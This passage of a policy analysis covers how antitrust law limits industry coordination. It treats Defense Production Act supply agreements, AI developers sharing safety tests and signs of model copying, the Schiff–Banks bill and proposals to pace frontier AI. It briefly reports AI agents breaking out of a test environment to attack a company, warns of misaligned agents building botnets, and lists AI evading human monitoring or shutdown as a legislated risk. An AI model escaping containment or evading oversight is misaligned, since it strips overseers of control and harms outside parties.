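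Section 708 also covers what companies do while developing an agreement, so they can discuss a division of work that the Attorney General later rejects, but they cannot carry it out without approval.

Toto and colleagues identified a gap in the defence. Lawyers who bring class actions often add claims under state consumer protection law, or claims that a company enriched itself unjustly. The defence might not block these claims, because the laws behind them are arguably neither antitrust laws nor "similar" to them. Toto and colleagues argued that it should. They cited a federal judge who, in a 2015 drug case, had refused to let plaintiffs use a list of such state claims to get around the limits of antitrust law. They also argued that the federal Act should override state laws that interfere with it. Both arguments are reasonable, but in 2020 they were still urging the Justice Department to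 adopt them, so companies could not count on either. Toto and colleagues also found little guidance on when a company acts "for the purpose" of violating antitrust law.

### Medical supplies in 2020

On 27 March 2020, two weeks after declaring a national emergency over COVID-19, President Donald Trump invoked section 708 for medical supplies. According to the Congressional Research Service, his order authorised the health secretary to arrange voluntary agreements to help companies expand production and distribution. Trump gave the Department of Homeland Security the same power.

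The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of that department, put an agreement on critical medical supplies into effect on 17 August, 143 days after the order. The agreement and the later plans of action for particular goods, beginning with protective equipment, came too late to help with the shortages of the first wave.

Section 708's fixed waiting periods account for little of this delay. The law requires a ten-day wait before the first talks and seven days' notice of each meeting, and it does not clearly prevent the two periods from overlapping. Drafting, negotiation and approval can take much longer. Toto and colleagues called the procedure "cumbersome" in April 2020, though they expected officials to move quickly.

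Companies could get some reassurance faster through the ordinary procedures of the Justice Department and the FTC, which promised to answer any COVID-related request within seven days. A business review letter from the Justice Department gives less protection than section 708, but Toto and colleagues noted that the Department had never brought criminal charges against a company over a plan it had cleared that way. A company that only wanted to share information about inventories could reasonably choose the letter, while section 708 was more useful to companies that needed to divide orders or set production levels together.

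The comparison is somewhat unfair to section 708, because a request for a letter describes a plan that companies have already worked out, while the 143 days include time spent working one out. The agreement could also have helped with later waves or with planning for the next pandemic. But any increase in output would be hard to credit to the agreement, because Congress also spent heavily on supplies. In 2020 and 2021 it provided $11 billion for use under the Defense Production Act, most of it specifically for the pandemic. A useful test would compare how long similar supplies took to reach hospitals with and without a plan of action.

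### Nuclear fuel

The Energy Department runs a consortium of American nuclear companies under section 708. In April 2026 the Justice Department approved the consortium's updated agreement and plans of action (*Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary Agreement*). The aim is to end the country's reliance on foreign enriched uranium.

Nuclear fuel is made in several stages. Mines and mills produce uranium concentrate, and conversion plants turn it into a gas. Enrichment plants raise the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, deconversion plants turn the gas back into a solid, and fabricators make it into fuel. A company has little reason to expand a conversion plant unless it expects enrichment plants to buy the extra gas, and the owners of those plants may be waiting for more conversion capacity. If they all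 commit at once, each can invest with less risk.

Ordinary supply contracts could solve much of this problem, and antitrust law is usually lenient about contracts between a buyer and a seller. Companies need more legal protection when two rivals at the same stage of production discuss who will build which plant. An agreement between them could prevent them from building too much of one thing and too little of another. It could also shield both from competition for years, since uranium plants are expensive and new competitors are rare.

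The Justice Department's announcement gives the consortium's aims but no figures for output or time saved. Ted Garrish, the assistant energy secretary for nuclear power, said that he was "looking forward to rapid progress on near term goals". The consortium's members work at different stages of production, and such companies tend to gain from each other's expansion. The consortium would therefore be one of the more promising tests of section 708 if the Energy Department published comparable figures for plants that are and aren't covered by the plans.

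### Munitions

On 11 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Defense Secretary power to arrange voluntary agreements among munitions companies. The memorandum cites fragile supply chains and production bottlenecks, problems that the war with Iran had made more urgent. In April the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that the United States might have used more than half its stock of four critical munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war intensifies concerns*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that there was a crisis.

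Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for the defence industry, had been pushing for the arrangement for nine months. He said it would let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*. He wanted to bring together all the makers of solid rocket motors, which power many missiles. The Pentagon had long worried about having too few suppliers, but 10 to 12 companies now wanted to make the motors.

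If all the suppliers met, they could tell officials which shared parts are scarce and how large an order would justify a new factory. But 12 companies might also decide that the market has room for only four, and discuss which four. Fewer suppliers would then bid for the Pentagon's next contract. The companies would risk prosecution for such an understanding unless the Pentagon wrote the limit on suppliers into an agreement under section 708 and the Attorney General found that nothing less restrictive would work.

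The June memorandum was only a first step, so it had not yet changed output. When output does change, it will be hard to isolate the memorandum's effect, because the Pentagon also asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for the 2027 fiscal year, including $5.6 billion for missile and munitions production, and was already investing $1 billion in L3Harris's rocket motor business.

The government moved much faster in the Korean War, when it approved 30 agreements within a year. This was easier because the original immunity did not require the safeguards introduced in 1975, but officials were also mobilising the whole economy for war. The comparison suggests that the modern safeguards slow approval. It does not show how much production the delay has prevented, because a count of agreements does not measure how many tanks or shells they added.

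### What supply agreements show about safety work

Supply agreements usually have a commercial incentive behind them that safety work often lacks. A rocket motor company wants to sell more motors and the government will pay for them, so the company may need only permission to coordinate with its competitors. The gas heater makers in the earlier example, whose customers would not pay extra for a safety device, would both have been better off if nobody had developed it. Even if officials had approved a joint project and watched every meeting, the companies would have had no reason to finish it. An agreement that required them to spend a certain amount or meet a deadline would have given them a reason, but they could have declined to sign it.

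Officials can also judge a supply agreement more easily than an agreement on safety research, because a company that promised 1,000 motors a month and delivers 600 has fallen short. A company that is slow at safety research can say the problem is hard, as the American carmakers did about exhaust controls. They were partly right, and a government representative without technical knowledge would have had trouble telling a real obstacle from an excuse, even with a full transcript.

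Supervision would still have made parts of the smog programme difficult to continue. With two antitrust officials present, the carmakers' engineering committee would probably not have discussed delaying exhaust controls until the 1967 models so openly, and the Attorney General could not easily have found the delay necessary for national defence. The companies might have reached the same understanding in private, but section 708 would not have protected it.

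An agreement on a common date would be a better candidate for approval if it brought devices to market sooner. The Attorney General would first have to ask whether the government could get the same result without an agreement. For crankcase devices in 1961, the obvious alternative was a law. That option weakens the case for an agreement, though passing a law may take longer than an emergency allows.

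Testing is the part of the recent agreements that comes closest to safety work. Cadenazzi hoped that the munitions agreements would shorten certification, the process of proving that a product is fit to use. Suppose eight motor makers buy the same propellant ingredient, and each spends six months testing how it ages. One shared test would spare seven of them the work and could bring their motors into use sooner, without making them less safe. The companies could also use their meetings to press for weaker tests. The Pentagon has good reason to refuse, since its own forces would suffer if the motors failed.

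People who breathe city air have no similar role in the negotiations. Outsiders can send written views and usually attend meetings under section 708, but they need to understand the technical issues and hear about the meeting in time. Officials would represent them well only if the agreement's purpose was safety. If it was production, officials might welcome a weaker test because it would help them meet their own target.

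Nothing in section 708 limits it to agreements that raise output, although its title refers to expanding production and supply. A safety agreement would have to be based on a threat to national defence, which would rule out many ordinary hazards, and it is disputed whether AI developers could meet that condition. Companies agreeing to hold back a product would also have to satisfy the Attorney General that a less restrictive agreement would not work. The supply agreements of 2020 and 2026 offer little guidance on how strictly the Attorney General would apply that test to companies asking to produce less, because in those cases officials wanted companies to produce more.

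### The Act's renewal in 2026

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950. In the past 40 years Congress has let the Act lapse at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. In December 2025 it moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026.

Congress renewed the Act again before that date, but only for ten weeks. Section 2004 of the stopgap funding bill, as published in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) gives the date as 3 September and lists defence production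 among the programmes the law extended.

Section 708 did not depend on this renewal, because it is one of four provisions exempt from the expiry date. Companies with an approved agreement would therefore have kept their defence during the 2025 lapse. By contrast, the antitrust protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapses whenever that Act does.

A lapse could still cause trouble for new agreements, because the Act defines "national defense" in a different section, which does expire. Without that definition, a company's opponents could argue that an epidemic or a power shortage does not count as a threat to national defence. Section 708 is permanent, which suggests that Congress wanted the legal defence to survive a lapse. A court might well reject the argument for that reason, but a cautious lawyer would have to consider it.

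A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the expiring provisions to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on 15 April 2026. The bill would also give more weight to public health events in the definition of national defence, which should make it easier to justify an agreement like the 2020 one. But nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by 13 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the same five-year extension to a larger House bill.

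The annual defence bill, which included the 2018 and 2025 renewals, was the obvious place for another, but its passage was still uncertain on 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that Congress would either pass a larger package before the December deadline or extend at least some expiring programmes into early 2027.

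## AI developers sharing safety information and tests, 2019 to 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already exchange some safety information under ordinary antitrust law. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then working with OpenAI, made the case for such cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), arguing that competition could lead developers to underinvest in safety. In a passage quoted by Felstead, they wrote that all the developers "would be better off if they could all cooperate", but that each believes it gains by defecting.

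Suppose two developers each expect to earn $10 billion from a new model, and each month's head start moves $2 billion from the slower one to the faster one. A developer that skips safety testing can expect to lose $3 billion to accidents. If testing takes three months, skipping it leaves a developer $6 billion better off before accident losses, whether or not its rival tests, so both skip it. Neither gets a head start, and each earns $7 billion instead of the $10 billion it would earn if both tested.

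Rivalry had the opposite effect on the gas heater makers whose buyers preferred the safer heater, because each firm feared being the one without the safety device. AI developers may face both situations. Business customers will notice a model that leaks their data, but few would pay extra for one that is less useful to someone building a biological weapon.

The two developers could solve their problem by promising to wait for each other, but a court might condemn that promise as a limit on output. Sharing test methods could solve it without such a promise. If pooling their methods cuts testing to one month, a developer that skips it gains only $2 billion and still loses $3 billion, so each will test regardless of what the other does. This works only if developers pay for their own accidents. If outsiders bore most of the $3 billion, each developer would skip even a one-month test.

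### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

Sharing is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details of how it works, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members have exchanged or whether any led to a fix. The nuclear institute is secretive too, but its grades affect what its members pay for insurance. A Forum member that receives warnings but shares none faces no comparable penalty.

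The Forum also does not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any start-up, according to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security. If members discover a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, developers outside the Forum may be the last to learn of it.

### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models made few errors in a test for false statements because they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions.

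A developer's tests may miss a fault because they share the assumptions of the people who built the model, and a rival's tests are less likely to share them. Publishing the results also gives developers a commercial incentive to improve, since customers can see which company did worse. The carmakers' rule of a single announcement had removed that incentive.

The companies tested only released models, so users had already been exposed to any faults the tests found. Testing unreleased models would catch faults earlier, but it would also show each company what its rival was about to launch, as the carmakers' meeting of December 1968 did. Felstead suggests that the companies may have tested only released models because they feared regulators.

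### Sharing signs of copying

Developers have also begun to cooperate against distillation, which means training a cheaper copy of a model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Google and OpenAI have published similar findings.

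Anthropic's figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. This makes copying hard to spot one account at a time, and harder if the copier spreads its questions over several developers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, listed information that developers could usefully pool, including network addresses, patterns of behaviour and "hashed prompts". A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two companies that received the same question would compute the same code, so they could find the match without showing each other what their customers had typed.

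Reports appeared in April 2026 that American developers were sharing information about attempts to copy their models. This cooperation seems to have been narrow. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify copying, and had not discussed how to counter it. Each company therefore had to decide alone which accounts to block.

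Part of the legal difficulty is that a suspected copier is also a customer. A developer that tells another an account looks fraudulent is passing on a technical warning, but if the two agree not to serve the account holder, they have organised a boycott, which courts sometimes treat as per se illegal.

Meserole said that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that copying had helped to cut the lead to between 4 and 6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute instead compared closed models with "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and alter, and found that the gap in cyber skills fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Neither comparison separates the effect of copying from the progress that other laboratories made by themselves.

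Stopping copiers may improve safety, because a developer can monitor a closed model and block misuse, while anyone who downloads an open-weight copy can easily remove its safeguards. It also protects developers from cheaper competitors, so they would want to stop copying even if the copies were harmless. Their eagerness to cooperate on this is therefore weak evidence that they would cooperate on safety work that earns them nothing.

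### The withdrawn guidelines

The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaborations in December 2024, saying the text relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect changes in the law. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented as a commissioner, now chairs the FTC. When the agencies asked in 2026 what should replace the guidelines, RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others urged that any replacement cover AI safety. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against copying.

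In September, 21 months after the guidance was withdrawn, developers revived the subject by requesting an antitrust waiver. No replacement had appeared by then, but the Justice Department was considering updated guidance, according to Mondaq.

The old guidelines would have given the Forum less assurance than their supporters imply. Their general safe harbour covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market, and the Forum, which includes most of the leading American developers, would almost certainly exceed that limit. Above it, the guidelines explained how the agencies would weigh benefits against harms, which is useful to a company's lawyers but did not guarantee that a collaboration would go unchallenged. New guidelines would help more if they named particular activities, such as testing one another's models, and said that the agencies would not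 challenge them at any market share.

### How well the 1984 Act fits

A Just Security article is less hopeful than Felstead about the 1984 Act. It argues that formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving security research, so the Act's notification process "will generally not be available". It also objects that business review letters and FTC advisory opinions often take months.

The objection holds for some exchanges. Suppose a researcher at one company finds that a certain phrase makes models give instructions for a cyberattack, and wants to warn a counterpart at another company the next day. They have no written agreement to notify, and two companies that have never worked together would not draft one overnight.

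Developers could sign one general agreement to exchange research on model vulnerabilities, notify the agencies once, and then share any findings it covers by telephone, without signing a new agreement for each warning. The Forum's members already had an information-sharing agreement. If they signed it on the day they announced it, 28 March 2025, they had until 26 June to notify the agencies. If they missed that date, they would have lost only the limit on damages.

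The Act's limited scope is a bigger problem than its speed. It protects research, and sharing a list of suspicious accounts is closer to security work. It also excludes agreements that restrict marketing, so it would not protect a joint decision to refuse a customer or postpone a model's release. A registered venture can still face years of litigation, which a cautious lawyer may fear as much as the damages.

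### The Schiff–Banks bill

Schiff, a California Democrat, and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a stronger protection on 23 July 2026. Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the same proposal in the House, where it went to the Judiciary Committee. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* is modelled on the cybersecurity law of 2015. It covers six risks:

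1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an organisation one of them controls, steals, copies, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes operators lose control of it, with serious effects on security or public health.
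4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the first four outcomes.
6. AI is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill would protect two kinds of conduct. Companies could exchange information or "assistance", which includes staff, software, hardware and data, to deal with a listed risk. They would not have to notify anyone, which addresses the complaint about the 1984 Act. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing, use or release of AI to reduce a listed risk, if they first described the risk and the proposed restriction to the Justice Department in writing. These notices would not be public.

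The protection for sharing information does not cover price fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotts or exchanges of prices and costs. These exclusions do not apply to agreements on delays and limits, so the main safeguard for those agreements is the requirement of an exclusive purpose. The table compares the bill with the 1984 Act.

| What developers might do | 1984 Act | Schiff–Banks bill |
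|---|---|---|
| Test each other's models for help with weapons | Protected as joint research | Protected |
| Test each other's models for flattery or false statements | Protected as joint research | Usually not, because neither is a listed risk |
| Share signs of copying by a Chinese laboratory | Doubtful, because it is closer to security work than research | Protected if the copying seriously threatens national security or benefits China |
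| Refuse together to serve a suspected copier | Excluded | Excluded as a boycott, unless it qualifies as a limit on use that they have notified |
| Agree to delay a model | Excluded | Protected after notice |

The bill would protect an exchange of information about copying by an American start-up only if the copying created a substantial risk of a listed outcome. It sets no such condition for copying by a Chinese laboratory. The condition would make it harder for the largest developers to use the exemption against smaller American rivals.

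### Proving an exclusive purpose

A company that relies on the exemption would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The bill allows only "an insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes. Companies that receive information must also use it for security and have internal controls that limit its use for anything else.

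Suppose three developers share evidence that a Chinese laboratory is copying their models. A software firm that used the laboratory's cheap model sues, claiming that the exchange cut off its access to the model and cost it $40 million. The firm finds an email in which a sales director celebrates the end of a cheap competitor. If the jury decides that protecting sales was a substantial part of the exchange's purpose, the exemption does not apply. The developers could then owe $120 million if the firm also proves an antitrust violation. If the exemption applies, they owe nothing. Under the 1984 Act, a registered venture that lost would owe $40 million plus interest and legal costs, whatever its motives.

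Congress dropped a similar test of motive in 1991, when it stopped requiring companies that relied on section 708 of the Defense Production Act to prove their good faith. Those companies also follow an approved plan, and officials attend their meetings. Under the Schiff–Banks bill, nobody would approve or monitor the exchanges, so the bill has to rely more on a strict test of motive. The exemption may therefore reassure companies least where safety and profit overlap.

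The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The companies would lose their defence if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions would probably increase the listed risks overall. Developers could increase those risks by agreeing to hold back a model that hospitals and power companies needed to find flaws in their networks.

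An article in Just Security describes abuse of the exemption as "highly unlikely" with these safeguards. It was written by people who had drafted their own proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

### The defence bill

The sponsors first tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill. Latta's amendment of 18 June, intended for the House version, required companies to notify both the Justice Department and the FTC before coordinating a delay. It gave no immunity if either agency decided the companies were acting in bad faith or engaging unreasonably in anticompetitive acts. Companies could therefore have lost their protection because officials changed their minds, perhaps after an election. The bill of 23 July leaves that judgment to a court.

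On 13 July Schiff and Banks filed a similar amendment to the Senate version of the defence bill, with the Justice Department as the only agency involved (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate could not vote on it because a motion to begin debating the bill failed the next day. Both amendments protected the exchange of information to coordinate "strategies" for a delay. The July bill also protects the agreement to delay.

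*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, though the word "sought" in the headline suggests that the arrangement did not hold. Congress had not enacted the exemption through the defence bill by early December, when negotiators were still finishing the text and it was not yet public (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

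If the final text omits the exemption, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. They should have some support, since Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican co-sponsor, are among the leaders of a new House group on AI safety (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Whitesides also backs an approach that relies more on the government. In October he and Pat Harrigan, another Republican co-sponsor, proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define copying attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets no deadline for the standards, so it could be slow to address a danger that its sponsors measure in months.

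### Selective access and smaller rivals

Critics of closer cooperation worry about the companies it leaves out. In 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model only to selected partners, under Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before attackers had similar tools. A security company with early access can find flaws in its customers' systems that a smaller competitor without it cannot, and so may win that competitor's customers.

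Antitrust law normally lets a company choose its customers, so Section 1 would not apply to Anthropic's choice if it acted alone. The objection becomes stronger if several developers choose customers together. Just Security argues that they may need to, because a copier needs access to only one of several similar models. One developer's caution, it says, achieves little if its rivals sell to everyone. But a shared list of approved customers could shut a small company out of every leading model.

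SEMATECH, the chip makers' consortium, faced the same complaint because its members got a head start on new tools. Developers could reduce the problem by publishing security criteria and admitting any company that meets them, much as the European safe harbour requires fair terms for outsiders. Strict criteria would still favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, while loose ones would admit companies that want to copy others' work. Measuring the harm from exclusion would require comparing how quickly partners and excluded companies fixed the same flaws.

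The September request for a waiver raised similar concerns. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies asked whether it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors. The Schiff–Banks bill covers developers of any size, but it does not require large ones to share anything with small ones.

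### Is the obstacle law or secrecy?

Developers and their allies mostly blame antitrust law. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law allows. The same year, the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious company lawyers were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation" between ordinary employees. Meserole's testimony is the most specific evidence for this view because it identifies a conversation that members did not have.

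Legal doubt did not prevent the Forum's information-sharing agreement, the tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, or the reported exchanges about copying, though it may have limited their depth. All three came after the agencies withdrew their guidelines, when the law was least certain.

Former and current enforcers say antitrust law does not forbid safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Joe Biden, said that "legitimate collaboration" on safety needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who leads the division now, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Private plaintiffs and states could still sue despite these statements.

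Commercial secrecy explains the gaps about as well as antitrust law does. A developer has reason to hide an unreleased model from its rivals whether or not sharing it is lawful, and Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. The two explanations are hard to separate because exchanging the plans that companies most want to keep secret also carries the most antitrust risk.

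Google is the only frontier developer among the bill's supporters listed in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), an announcement from Schiff's office. The list is weak evidence of the other developers' views, since a company can want a law without publicly supporting it.

Passing the bill would be a better test of what holds developers back. If they then began testing one another's unreleased models for the listed risks, existing law had probably been the obstacle. If they still tested only released models, secrecy would be the likelier reason. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, expects companies that can coordinate without legal risk to "lose the excuse for staying silent".

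## Proposals for AI developers to agree on a slower pace, 2023 to 2026

AI developers can share tests and warnings and still race to release the next model. Some people now want frontier developers to make pacing agreements, which are commitments to limit how fast they develop or release more capable models. Of all the cooperation proposed for AI, these agreements come closest to what the Justice Department accused the carmakers of, because competitors would jointly decide when a product goes on sale.

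In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would pause too.

### Pausing after a failed test

In the same year Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who study AI governance, proposed a scheme that ties each pause to a test result instead of a calendar date. As Felstead describes it, the scheme has five steps:

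1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and reduce the danger.
5. Work resumes once defined safety thresholds are met.

Suppose, as before, that each month's head start moves $2 billion from the slower of two developers to the faster one. If one fails a test and stops alone for three months, it loses $6 billion to its rival, so it has a strong reason to choose an easy test or explain away a bad result. Under the third step the rival stops too, so neither gains a head start and honest testing costs much less.

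It also gives developers reason to argue about which models count as similar. A developer that is far behind would want the leader to pause while its own weaker model is exempt, so that it could spend the three months catching up.

The rule for resuming has the most effect on the speed of safety work. If each developer may restart as soon as its own model meets the threshold, the first to do so gets a head start worth $2 billion a month. If everyone has to wait for the slowest, no developer gains by solving the problem first, as with the carmakers' single launch date. The five steps are compatible with either rule.

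### How the legal risk rises

Alaga and Schuett described several versions of their scheme. Felstead finds that the antitrust risk grows as the commitment gets stronger but would largely disappear if a statute required the pause.

| Version | What each developer commits to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; it decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because Section 1 covers only agreements |
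| Common auditor | A contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Higher, because one developer's failure stops another's work |
| Formal pact | A promise to the other developers | Highest, because a court may condemn it as per se illegal |
| Statute | Obeying the law | Largely none |

The auditor version is the hardest to classify. Each developer signs only with the auditor, much as four carmakers each accepted California's terms in 2019. But a court can treat separate contracts with one partner as a single agreement if each firm signs on the understanding that its rivals will sign too, and developers would have little reason to sign otherwise. Felstead considers this version more defensible than a formal pact, though he thinks it would still work like a joint restraint.

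The auditor could reduce the risk by stopping only the developer whose model failed, then immediately testing the others' models. If developer A fails on 1 March and the auditor needs a month to test developer B's similar model, B doesn't stop until its own model fails on 1 April. The public faces an extra month of danger from B's work, and A loses $2 billion to B. That loss restores some of A's reason to avoid a strict test.

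A formal pact would be the most durable arrangement but the hardest to defend legally. Holland & Knight, a law firm that has written guidance for companies considering pacing agreements, doubts that any safety argument would save an agreement whose sole purpose is to restrict output. It cites a 1990 case in which trial lawyers in Washington had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott per se illegal, despite the lawyers' argument that better pay would mean a better defence. Developers could reply that the lawyers stood to earn more from their boycott, whereas a company that holds back a model gives up revenue, at least at first.

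How companies describe and structure their agreement also matters. Holland & Knight sees a great difference between companies promising to slow down together and investing jointly in safety research while "independently determining" their timelines. The 1984 Act on joint research makes a similar distinction.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

By June 2026 Anthropic's research institute had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design its own successor without human help. The institute expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to Felstead, the institute wanted well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. The laboratories would also have to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.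 The institute wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wanted.

In July OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

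Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He warned that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of misaligned agents could build a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not want to halt training. He thought that slowing down for "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making models act as people intend. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

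1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices during training as well as afterwards.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Antitrust law mainly affects the second step, because Anthropic adopted the first by itself and governments would carry out the third. Holland & Knight gives the example of an agreement that would require a developer to obtain specified safety certifications before further developing or releasing a model that could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate. Amodei also suggested limiting the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve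 AI.

He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". In a footnote he mentioned government mediation or "waivers of antitrust restrictions". He wrote that the government would not have to take part in the talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". CBS News quoted this last passage in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

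Commentators have described the request differently. PYMNTS took it as protection for developing safety standards together. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, described it as permission to discuss joint limits on pace. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in the New Indian Express described it as permission to agree on those limits.

Talks that end without an agreement do not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, though a plaintiff may use them as evidence that an agreement exists. A waiver that covered only talks would let developers design a pact but not safely sign it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act covers both the talks and the resulting agreement, as would the Schiff–Banks bill.

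A waiver from the Justice Department and the FTC would also leave customers and states free to sue. If the agencies had issued a waiver the day after Amodei's essay, it would not have prevented the suit that subscribers filed five days later.

### The replies

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Altman did not think developers had to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. He is probably right about evaluators and joint testing, which don't require developers to promise to slow down. An agreement on speed would be much harder to defend under antitrust law.

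Current and former antitrust officials also doubted that developers needed an exemption. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, made his remark about moat-digging three days after the essay, and Woodward of the Justice Department thought existing law could allow for safety cooperation. Kanter, who led the department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that AI firms can make safe products without coordinating, according to Mondaq. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already covered "dangerous, unvetted or defective products".

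Kanter's and Khan's arguments are strongest when an AI model harms the developer's customers, who can change supplier or sue, and weaker when it harms other people. Liability also deters less once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. If a company worth $100 billion risks causing $500 billion of harm, it can lose only a fifth of the total, so it has too little reason to be careful.

Senators Schiff and Banks had already proposed protecting agreements to delay a model, while other lawmakers and some smaller technology companies feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request "a ruse" in its summary.

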